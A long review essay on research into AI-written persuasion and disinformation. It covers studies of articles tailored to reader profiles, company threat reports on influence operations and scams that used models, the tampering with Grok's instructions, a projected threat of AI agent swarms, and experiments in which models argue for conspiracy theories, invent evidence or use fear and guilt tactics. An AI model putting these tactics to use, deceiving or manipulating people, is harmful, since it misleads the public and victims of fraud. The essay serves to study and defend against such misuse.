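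Zugecova and colleagues asked six language models for articles on six false stories, such as the claim that planes spray chemtrails. The intended readers were students, parents, seniors, rural residents, city dwellers, European conservatives and European liberals. Some requests mentioned no group, some only named one, and others described one in detail. Judges rated each article's fit from 0 (no fit) to 3 (a good fit), with 2 for illogical or forced attempts. When they didn't refuse, five of the models wrote mostly well-fitted articles. More detailed descriptions improved the fit, which was best for European conservatives and worst for students and city dwellers.

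The model judges agreed with the human ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 between their average scores (1 would mean the same ranking). Their rounded averages were identical for only 56% of the articles, but agreed for 92% on whether the article was personalized at all. All five human judges had co-written the paper and knew how it described the groups. Those descriptions drew on European stereotypes, so a high score shows that an article matched a stereotype of parents or conservatives, though actual parents might have found it patronizing.

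Each of the 150 profiles in AI-TRAITS combines one of six countries, one of five generations and one of five political positions, from far left to far right. The models adapted 324 false stories to these profiles. One sample article, for an older right-wing American, featured a 67-year-old retired Marine from Texas. Oddly, 30 of the profiles assign a political position to children aged 12 or under.

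Texts were easiest to tailor to the reader's country. The model used to judge the texts rated 64% to 99% of each model's output as reflecting the reader's country, but only 15% to 85% as reflecting their generation. Mentioning a city or a national politician may be enough to fit a text to a country, whereas writing for a generation takes subtler cues.

Leite and colleagues had two annotators rate the fit of each sampled text on a three-level scale, but the annotators disagreed so often that the researchers reduced it to a yes-or-no question. Even then, agreement ranged from 0.10 for Hindi to 0.48 for Portuguese, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disagreements, and the model judge scored 0.68 out of 1 against the final labels. The paper calls this near-human reliability, which is a low standard because the annotators agreed so little.

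Macko's scores varied widely by language. On the same 0-to-3 scale, the average was 1.52 in English, 0.99 in German, and between 0.60 and 0.78 in the other eight languages. The judges may have been worse at reading those languages, but nearly a third of the texts in them also contained stray material, such as redundant or badly translated passages. Larger models did not always score higher. The highest average went to Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop and narrowly beat a version nearly seven times as large. Newer models tended to beat older ones, and all the models in these studies are now old, so current models would probably do better.

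None of the three studies measured whether anyone believed the articles. Zugecova and colleagues say so and list persuasiveness among the things researchers still need to assess. Leite and colleagues used software to count rhetorical techniques and found an average of 4.3 in the personalized texts, compared with 3.0 in the generic ones. They describe such changes as enhancing persuasiveness, and Macko later cites the study as showing that personalization can make disinformation more persuasive. But a text with more techniques could also put readers off, and the count covered only personalized texts that the model judge had already accepted as a good fit.

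### What models get wrong about readers

The articles in these studies addressed readers whose profiles were correct by definition, but a persuader writing to a real person has only fragments of information. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested how 12 models use such fragments. The models received three facts about each of 150 fictional users, then did tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's flat.

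In the paper's example, a user mentions being a software engineer, going climbing at the weekend and having a cat that knocked over their coffee. The model concludes that the user lives in a minimalist apartment, is probably single and enjoys indie rock. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim the model made about a user into one of four categories: stated by the user, reasonably inferred, based on a stereotype, or invented. The "over-inference rate" is the share of claims in the last two categories.

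Every model had an over-inference rate between 35% and 49%. On average, 31% of claims were invented and 10.5% came from stereotypes. A human annotator who checked 400 of the claims agreed with the judge's category for about 90% of them. The rate depends heavily on the task. It was 27% for choosing a present and 59% for describing the flat, a task that nearly requires the model to make things up. Claims counted as over-inference even if they happened to be true, so these figures are not error rates.

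Asking a model to check its own claims helped only partly. Qwen3-8B's over-inference rate was 13% by its own check and 49% by the judge's. Across the 12 models, those with the lowest self-check rates tended to over-infer the most, though with so few models this could be due to chance. Within a single model, the self-check was moderately good at separating well-supported claims from weaker ones.

Wrong guesses may also accumulate over a long conversation. In a pilot test of eight rounds, nine of the models steadily added inferred details to their profile of the user, typically 5 to 15 per round. The five that added the most almost never removed any. But the test used only two fictional users, and the models had instructions to keep earlier details.

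A wrong guess about the reader does a persuader more harm if the reader can see it. A resident without small children will notice at once if the model assumes they have some and writes about the bedroom wall, but they may not notice if it wrongly assumes they are cautious and stresses safety a little more.

The same fact can also lead to different outputs depending on how the model learns it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by indicating a user's gender, race or age in six ways, including a direct statement, a typical name and a past conversation. In one example, a model answered yes to a health question for a man, a woman and a non-binary person when it had only their past conversations, but no to all three when they stated their gender. Averaged over many questions, the models' answers were similar whichever cue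 they received, but direct statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. AI-TRAITS used direct statements, so it may overstate how far a model would adapt to a reader whose age and politics it had to infer from conversation.

A persuader who lacks information about real readers could have a model invent readers and test arguments on them, but the invented readers would probably be too much alike. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million fictional Americans and had models answer survey questions as each of them. The simulated 2024 presidential vote was closest to the real one when the personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. The simulated vote moved further left as models added more detail, and every state voted Democratic when the personas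 were free-form life stories written by Llama 3.1 70B.

The drift went beyond politics. As the personas became more detailed, they increasingly preferred the humanities to science and engineering, expensive environmentally friendly cars to cheap ones, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Changing the instructions to encourage neutrality made no substantial difference. A persuader who tested arguments about water meters on these personas would risk choosing arguments that appeal to progressives with these tastes rather than to the town as a whole.

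## Who might do this, and what has been seen so far?

Many kinds of persuader could use these methods, and they want different things from their readers. A threat model describes one kind of attacker, along with their means, target, route and goal. Five threat models cover most of the worries about tailored justifications.

| Actor | Aim | Audience | Access to a model | Channel | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
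| State influence operation | Mostly to sow doubt, sometimes to convert or to prompt action | Foreign publics and critics abroad | Commercial accounts, or open-weight models on its own machines | Planted articles, fake institutes, social media | Getting real people to read the material |
| Firm selling influence | Whatever the client orders, often to convert | Whoever the client chooses | Commercial accounts | Networks of fake personas | Showing the client results without losing its accounts |
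| Extremist or conspiracist group | To convert newcomers and harden sympathizers | People who are already curious or aggrieved | Open-weight models, or commercial ones if safeguards fail | Forums and private chats | Earning trust |
| Fraudster | To prompt action, usually a payment | People looking for love, work or money they have lost | Commercial accounts | Adverts, then private messages | Getting paid before the target grows suspicious |
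| Company or insider controlling a chatbot | To convert or harden | The chatbot's existing users | Direct control of its instructions | The chatbot itself | Users or colleagues noticing |

Each aim needs its own kind of evidence. To show that a campaign converts people, a researcher has to find readers who doubted the claim beforehand and measure their belief afterwards. Measuring belief would mostly miss hardening, because a resident who is already 95% sure that the water meters are dangerous can't become much surer. That resident may stop listening to the engineer who disagrees, so the researcher would have to test how the resident responds to a correction. A persuader who sows doubt succeeds if a resident who used to trust the water company now trusts nobody, even if the resident never believes the claim about radio waves. A fraudster succeeds only if the target pays, which the target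 may do while still half suspecting a trick.

### Planted articles and invented experts

State operations are the easiest to study because the companies that run commercial models look for them and publish what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one campaign from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these employees, rather than a model, seem to have produced much of what the center published. The operators did use ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to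 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The operators reported that in May 2026 they posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated at level 5 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads, from 1 to 6. However, the operators sometimes claimed successes that were not their doing, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

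The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and draft pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. The operators first had to persuade editors, and it is unclear how many readers they then reached, because a follower count doesn't show how many people opened an article.

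An older Russian campaign used the same trick. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes articles about African politics by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. The campaign's Facebook pages did much worse than its articles, and the largest had about 3,000 followers.

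OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an invented institution, the "International Burke Institute", whose index of national sovereignty favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. ChatGPT wrote only the posts and comments that promoted the site, and most of the posts drew few views.

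The author persona in all these campaigns is little more than a name and a credential. Williams thought that people mainly look for reputable sources. These operators seem to have agreed, since they put more effort into borrowing a reputation than into tailoring arguments to readers. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. The ones that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than the ones that relied on fake accounts.

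### Operators who run their own models

A refusal from one model doesn't stop an operator who can use another. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which appeared to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

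The user's other reports described 300 operators in one province and trials of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm those trials. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI saw the operation's paperwork, but the persuasive text came from models it could not monitor.

Much of this work aimed to silence critics rather than change their minds. The user described spreading a fake obituary for one dissident, filing thousands of complaints to get another's account restricted, and targeting dissidents' mental health. Of the four aims, this fits prompting action, because the operators wanted their critics to stop posting, and the user claimed that some did. Attempts to reach a wider public went badly. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) had over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found that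 videos from the Takaichi campaign had single-digit view counts.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Most threat reports describe an operation as it was when it was discovered, so they can't show what AI changed. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares one operation before and after it adopted AI. The operators of DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, copied articles from other websites almost word for word until about 20 September 2023, when they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers knew this because the model's notes sometimes appeared in the published articles. One note described an article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump and portraying Democrats and Joe Biden negatively.

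The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the busier part of the earlier period, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that other changes at the same time, such as more staff, contributed to the increase.

When the site copied articles, it relied on sources that already had the slant it wanted, mainly a few hyperpartisan outlets. Once it used a language model to change the tone, it could take stories from mainstream outlets and translate Russian state media. Wack and colleagues also measured topic diversity with entropy, which is higher when a text is spread more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, though the paper describes it as almost double. The researchers calculated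 entropy for each article before averaging, so the increase shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site as a whole covered a wider range.

To test persuasion directly, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 American adults. Reading either kind substantially raised agreement with an article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not significant, and people found the website equally credible in both cases. AI let the operators publish more without an obvious loss of quality. The survey doesn't show how many people the site persuaded, because participants were shown the articles and might never have come across them otherwise.

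DCWeekly's rewritten articles were mostly background that made the site look like a working newspaper, so that its invented stories would seem credible. The best known of these was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it. DCWeekly did use a model to fit text to an audience's politics, but the story that spread furthest was a carefully crafted fiction, and its success may have had little to do with AI.

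### Influence for hire

A firm that sells influence can reuse its personas for successive clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that used Claude to write content and to decide, based on each fake account's political persona, when the account would comment on, like or share real users' posts. Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas* reports that the business ran more than 100 personas for clients in several countries and engaged with tens of thousands of real users. The personas held moderate views, which may have helped them avoid the caricature that models tend to produce. Their moderation also suggests that the firm was nudging opinion rather than trying to convert anyone in one conversation.

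Other cases have a commercial side. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation that produced both promotional material for an African news brand and adverts for unlicensed gambling, which suggests a marketing company that also sells covert political work. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT work on proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

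These firms have to satisfy clients, who may never learn whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. In a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a hired operator in Pakistan had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and to send daily progress updates. The accounts mostly commented on the operation's own articles. OpenAI thought the activity was designed to look like engagement rather than to achieve it. If clients pay for volume, this market's growth is weak evidence that its product works.

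Legitimate campaigns now hold the kind of conversation with voters that covert operators would want. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American candidates who used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. The campaigns give the chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging people. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what each voter cares about, and in some cases try to change the voter's mind. Human canvassers also record voters' concerns and try to persuade them, and voters who know that a candidate sent the texts can discount them.

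Another work titled *Generative Propaganda* reports interviews with people who make or fight propaganda in India and Taiwan. The Indian creators wanted to persuade more than to deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. This is evidence that secrecy isn't always worthwhile, although people with more to hide were presumably less likely to agree to interviews.

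### Recruiters and fraudsters

Extremist and conspiracist groups are the persuaders most likely to want a long private conversation with someone who already half agrees. The Rudnev campaign is the nearest case in OpenAI's reports from 2026. Users of some of its Russian-language accounts asked ChatGPT for material promoting women's groups, including messages to strangers, that mentioned yoga, meditation and shamanism. Journalists have described such activities as a way to recruit for the alleged cult. OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were, and it reported no evidence that anyone joined one. This is weak evidence for the threat model, but recruitment through private messages would leave few public traces, particularly if the recruiter used an open-weight model.

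There is more evidence of fraud. OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages: an approach to a stranger, a message that stirs strong emotion, and a demand for money. One operation, probably in Cambodia, bought adverts aimed at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating agency. Human scammers using ChatGPT then took over parts of the conversation and pressed the target to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. Anthropic (2025) also lists a romance scam bot among its case studies of misuse.

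Another Cambodian group targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking it to sound like a lawyer, but also to make fake bar membership cards. They also produced fake confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from seeking outside help. The FBI warned that the operation exploited victims' distress and targeted older people in particular.

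This is the documented case closest to a persona built for vulnerable readers. The scammers chose people who urgently wanted to believe they could get their money back, then used a lawyer persona to give them reasons to believe it. In Williams's terms, the demand for the conclusion was already there. But the scammers tailored the persona to a group rather than to each victim's known weaknesses, and there was no comparison with a scam run without a model. OpenAI judged that a scam's success depends a good deal on how it finds its targets, such as through a well-placed advert, however much it uses AI.

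### When the persuader controls the chatbot

Whoever writes a popular chatbot's instructions already has an audience. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising the false claim of a genocide against South Africa's white minority in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. In some replies, it wrote that it had instructions to accept the claim as real.

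xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions on X, which directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke its rules, but it did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

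This was crude persuasion, with no reader profile and hardly any argument. Users noticed within hours because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. A bias that appeared only when somebody asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. It would also have reached people who wanted an answer, and *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* suggests they might have taken it for an independent opinion. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders check for this, but it wouldn't reveal a bias introduced by a company through post-training.

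It is unknown how many users believed the claims about South Africa, but the episode shows that a person with the right access can change what a widely used chatbot tells everyone. It also shows why a company might be the most capable of the five persuaders. A chatbot's users start the conversation themselves and often explain what is worrying them, whereas a state has to get an article past an editor and a fraudster has to pay for adverts.

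### How much the threat reports can show

Companies and researchers have documented persuaders using language models, and have often recorded how much those persuaders publish and how far it spreads. Volume and spread are weak evidence of persuasion. For example, the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread, would give a high rating to a false story that politicians and newspapers repeated only to mock it.

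How many people see a post may depend little on its text. A user linked to Rybar generated seven tweets from a single request, and six accounts on X posted one each. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI's explanation that the size of the accounts made the difference is hard to dispute, though the tweets weren't identical and six posts are too few to prove it.

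Operators have occasionally written for a single person. Users in China gave ChatGPT screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and asked for a job offer that flattered the recipient's background, probably as a first step toward recruiting an informant. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the group's emails, and found no sign that anybody replied. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was criticizing the United States. That looks like an attempt at hardening, because the influencer already held the view the operators wanted to spread.

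Neither group of operators tuned a persona to a known psychological vulnerability, such as loneliness or paranoia, and neither case produced evidence that the target's beliefs changed. The Cambodian scammers may have come closer to such tuning in private, since a scammer who talks to someone for weeks learns a great deal about them. But their records tracked payments, which don't show how much of the effect came from the model's words and how much from the scammer's persistence.

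Finding no such cases is only modest evidence that none exist. Each company sees little beyond what happens on its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations, scams and five other kinds of harm, but only in activity that involved Claude. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately will be discovered only through mistakes or visible posts, and careful operators make fewer mistakes. Companies that sell models also have some reason to emphasize that AI text makes little difference, though the view counts in their reports generally support that claim.

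### The argument about AI swarms

Campaigns may have had weak results so far because people still run them by hand. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of malicious swarms, which they define as groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can operate across several platforms.

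At the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Yet just 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of what it posted there, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this was partly because human labour is slow and expensive. They argue that AI agents could work around the clock, join a community, learn its slang, and spend months becoming familiar members of it. The agents could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever did best.

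The main danger in this account is false consensus, which doesn't require any single argument to be good. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to accept it. If thirty residents in a town's online forum seem to have independently developed the same worry about the water meters, their agreement looks like evidence, although one persuader may control all thirty accounts. A swarm could make the agreement look even more independent by giving each resident a different reason. It could also flood the web with text meant for the training data of future models. Schroeder and colleagues think the pro-Russian "Pravda" network is already doing this, because it duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit.

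Schroeder and colleagues say that these harms depend on platforms that reward coordinated posting, and that growing public distrust of unverified content, or a move toward smaller communities and trusted news outlets, could reduce them. They cite laboratory evidence that models can change beliefs, but the complete swarm they describe is a projection.

The documented campaigns suggest two objections. The first is that operators have not lacked text. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-enabled operations rely on mass-produced, provocative content that gets little engagement. More of it would not obviously help. Operators lack readers and established accounts, and platforms keep removing their accounts. The campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, by the Chinese user's own count.

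The other objection is that a swarm can improve its messages only if enough people respond to them. Suppose 1% of viewers share one version of a post and 1.2% share another. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably takes about 43,000 views of each version. Many of the accounts in these reports got fewer than ten views per post. Agents could need fewer views if they pooled results across similar messages, but they would still be learning what people share rather than what they believe.

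A patient operation could partly overcome both objections. Agents that spent a year chatting about gardening in a local forum would build an audience before they mentioned water meters, and their conversations would provide richer information than view counts. They would also look less like the spam that platforms have learned to remove. The business that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had a rudimentary version of this. It maintained lasting personas and used a model to choose their actions, but choosing when to like a post is much simpler than learning how to change a neighbour's mind.

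## Can a model arguing for a false claim make people believe it?

Threat reports count posts and views, but experimenters can ask people what they believe before and after they talk with a model. In the most direct test, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 American adults each discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Two other groups have tested models on questions without an agreed right answer, such as whether a government policy is a good idea. Their results are weaker evidence about false beliefs, but better evidence about where a model's persuasive power comes from and how much of it depends on manipulation.

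### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Participants first described a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed it. A model checked that they were in fact unsure, and a separate step summarized the theory in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Costello and colleagues kept only the people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued for or against the theory. Each conversation opened with the participant's own description, so the model could respond to that person's version of the theory.

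Participants sent an average of four or five messages per conversation, about 120 words in total. The models wrote about 820 words per conversation in the first experiment and about 2,580 in the fourth. The median conversation lasted between 5 and 10 minutes, depending on the experiment. The models were told to argue like a confident expert and, in every experiment except the third, were allowed to invent evidence.

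In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards produced the 13.6-point rise and the 12.1-point fall. In the second, with 814 people, the ordinary GPT-4o produced a similar rise and fall, so OpenAI's safeguards at the time did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the side arguing against the theory. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2, which almost always refused to promote a theory. It had the same instructions as the other three models, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o had complied with similar ones. This suggests that a developer can train a capable model to refuse, though that only stops persuaders who depend on that model.

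None of the four experiments had a control group that skipped the persuasion. This weakens the comparison between the two sides more than it weakens the overall result. In the first experiment, the two changes add up to a gap of 25.7 points, which is hard to attribute to anything other than the persuasion because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. But if answering the question a second time lowers everyone's rating by 3 points, the case for the theory actually added 16.6 points and the case against removed only 9.1. The finding that both sides were about equally persuasive assumes that ratings would not have changed without the persuasion.

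Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to a study, apparently an earlier one by Costello, that had found models can talk people out of conspiracy theories. The researchers themselves found the errors in their data, and they say the main conclusion held when they recalculated it.

Some of the theories may not have been false. Participants chose their own, and the common topics included the moon landing, the 9/11 attacks, and the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains a serious hypothesis. Nearly half of the descriptions didn't fit any common topic. The results therefore show that a model can strengthen people's belief in a theory they chose and already half believed, and most of these theories were probably wrong.

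People also seemed to enjoy hearing the case for the theory. In the experiments with GPT-4o, they rated the model more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more. Most people already know the official account of the moon landing, so the case against it may have contained more that was new to them. Participants did not rate the model lower for misleading them, presumably because few of them noticed.

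A conversational style may make false information easier to accept. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was wildly wrong. The chatty style made them less likely to see it as a machine without human intuition. Trusting a chatbot isn't the same as believing a particular claim, but it could make a reader less likely to check one.

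### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against a theory worked as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points, while arguing for one raised belief by just under 5.

Part of the drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by promoting the theory, then started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory but was still significantly less persuasive than without the constraint.

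To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model with web access score each factual claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). With the constraint, the ordinary GPT-4o's average score rose from 77 to 90 when it argued for a theory and from 89 to 91 when it argued against one. GPT-4o could evidently distinguish its false claims from its true ones, since it mostly dropped the false ones when told to.

The model had not relied mainly on lies. Even when the version without safeguards was free to make things up, only about a fifth of its claims for the theories scored below 40 for accuracy. In the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points, about the average increase. This doesn't show that lying didn't help, because those conversations may have been about more plausible theories, for which the model had more true material to use.

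The effect that remained under the truth constraint probably came from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. In the water-meter town, a truthful model could tell a resident that the meters transmit day and night, that the manufacturer once settled a lawsuit, and that the council chose it without inviting other bids. But the lawsuit could have been about late deliveries, and the council might have needed the meters quickly. A fact-checker checking each line would find nothing to correct, because the false belief comes from what the model left out and how it ordered the rest.

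The size of the constraint's effect is uncertain because it comes from comparing separate experiments. Costello and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a truthful or an unconstrained model, and the people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two. They also did not preregister the third experiment separately. However, the case against the theories worked equally well in all three experiments, which suggests that the people in the third were not generally harder to persuade.

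A truth constraint is most useful to a company that wants its chatbot to be honest with customers or employees who may try to misuse it. A persuader who writes the instructions can leave the constraint out. It would protect people from that persuader only if the developer had trained the model to follow it regardless of instructions, and even then the persuader could mislead people with true statements.

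### Corrections and public posts

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the model might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a second model, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Afterwards, they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

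This shows that a few minutes with a persuasive model need not have a lasting effect, but the correction was made under nearly ideal conditions. It came immediately and addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and the people who had arranged the deception admitted to it. Participants could also guess which answer the researchers now hoped for. A resident misled about water meters in a private chat might never learn there was anything to correct, and the water company would have to guess what the resident had heard.

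The fourth experiment also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Five models judged each post's stance, which could range from −50 (against the theory) to 50 (for it). The researchers multiplied the stance by the chance of sharing, so a post with a stance of 40 that its writer was 25% likely to share would score 10.

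These scores changed a great deal when people heard the case against a theory, but little when they heard the case for it. GPT-5.2 may explain part of this difference, since it refuses to promote the theories and so is unlikely to inspire posts in their favour. But it was only one of four models, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People may also worry that publicly endorsing a conspiracy theory will harm their reputation, but have no such worry about debunking one.

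If people behave the same way on real platforms, a persuader can't count on the newly persuaded to spread the message. That would hinder an influence operation that needs its readers to recruit others, but not a fraudster, who wants the victim to keep quiet.

### Does manipulation help?

Akbulut and colleagues told a model to exploit fear or guilt, an instruction Costello and colleagues did not give when they let their models lie. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using three kinds of decision. Some participants considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided a hypothetical sum between two invented investment funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

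About a third of the participants talked with a model instructed to push them toward one option using specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or make up information. The rest read a set of cards that favoured one option. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows what a model adds to biased written material, not the full effect of persuasion.

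Afterwards, participants could use some of their bonus to act on their choice. In the policy task, they could donate to a campaign group. In the investment task, they could stake an extra $1 (or a similar sum in local currency) on their chosen strategy, and in the health task, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
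|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted side: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the promoted side: investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the promoted side: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The switching figures cover only people who began on the other side. Both models did much better than the cards on investments and moderately better on policies. In the health task, the model told to manipulate did somewhat better than the cards, while the other model did no better. Participants found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

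The models had less effect on what people did with their money than on their opinions. The effect on money was significant only in the investment task, where it is hard to interpret. People staked their dollar on their own final strategy, so talking about investing could have made them more confident in their plan without persuading them to do what the model argued for. In the policy task, more people agreed to sign a petition after talking with a model (39% or 40%, compared with 34% after reading the cards), but signing cost them no money.

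The instructions to manipulate had a large effect on the model's replies and a much smaller one on people. Another model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Yet the two models did not differ significantly on any outcome in the policy task. Across all three tasks, the model told to manipulate did significantly better on only three of twelve outcomes.

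Both models had a fixed goal and would present one side, which may explain most of their persuasive effect. Even the model told to manipulate used none of the eight tactics in about 70% of its replies. The tactics may also have partly cancelled each other out. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

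Those are correlations, however, and the causation could be reversed. A model might appeal to fear only after gentler arguments had failed, in which case these appeals would appear most often in conversations with stubborn people, however well they worked. The tactic counts are also rough, because the model that did the counting was accurate on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult ones. To find out whether appeals to fear work, researchers would have to assign them at random, which Akbulut and colleagues did not do.

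This result complicates chatbot monitoring. Software that flags threats, guilt trips and false deadlines would catch much of what the model told to manipulate wrote, but would miss most of what the subtler model wrote. On policy questions, the two were about equally persuasive.

### Models against champion debaters

A 13-point change in belief is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with expert humans in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions. The effects below are differences, on a scale from 0 to 100, from a control group that chatted with a model about something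 unrelated.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
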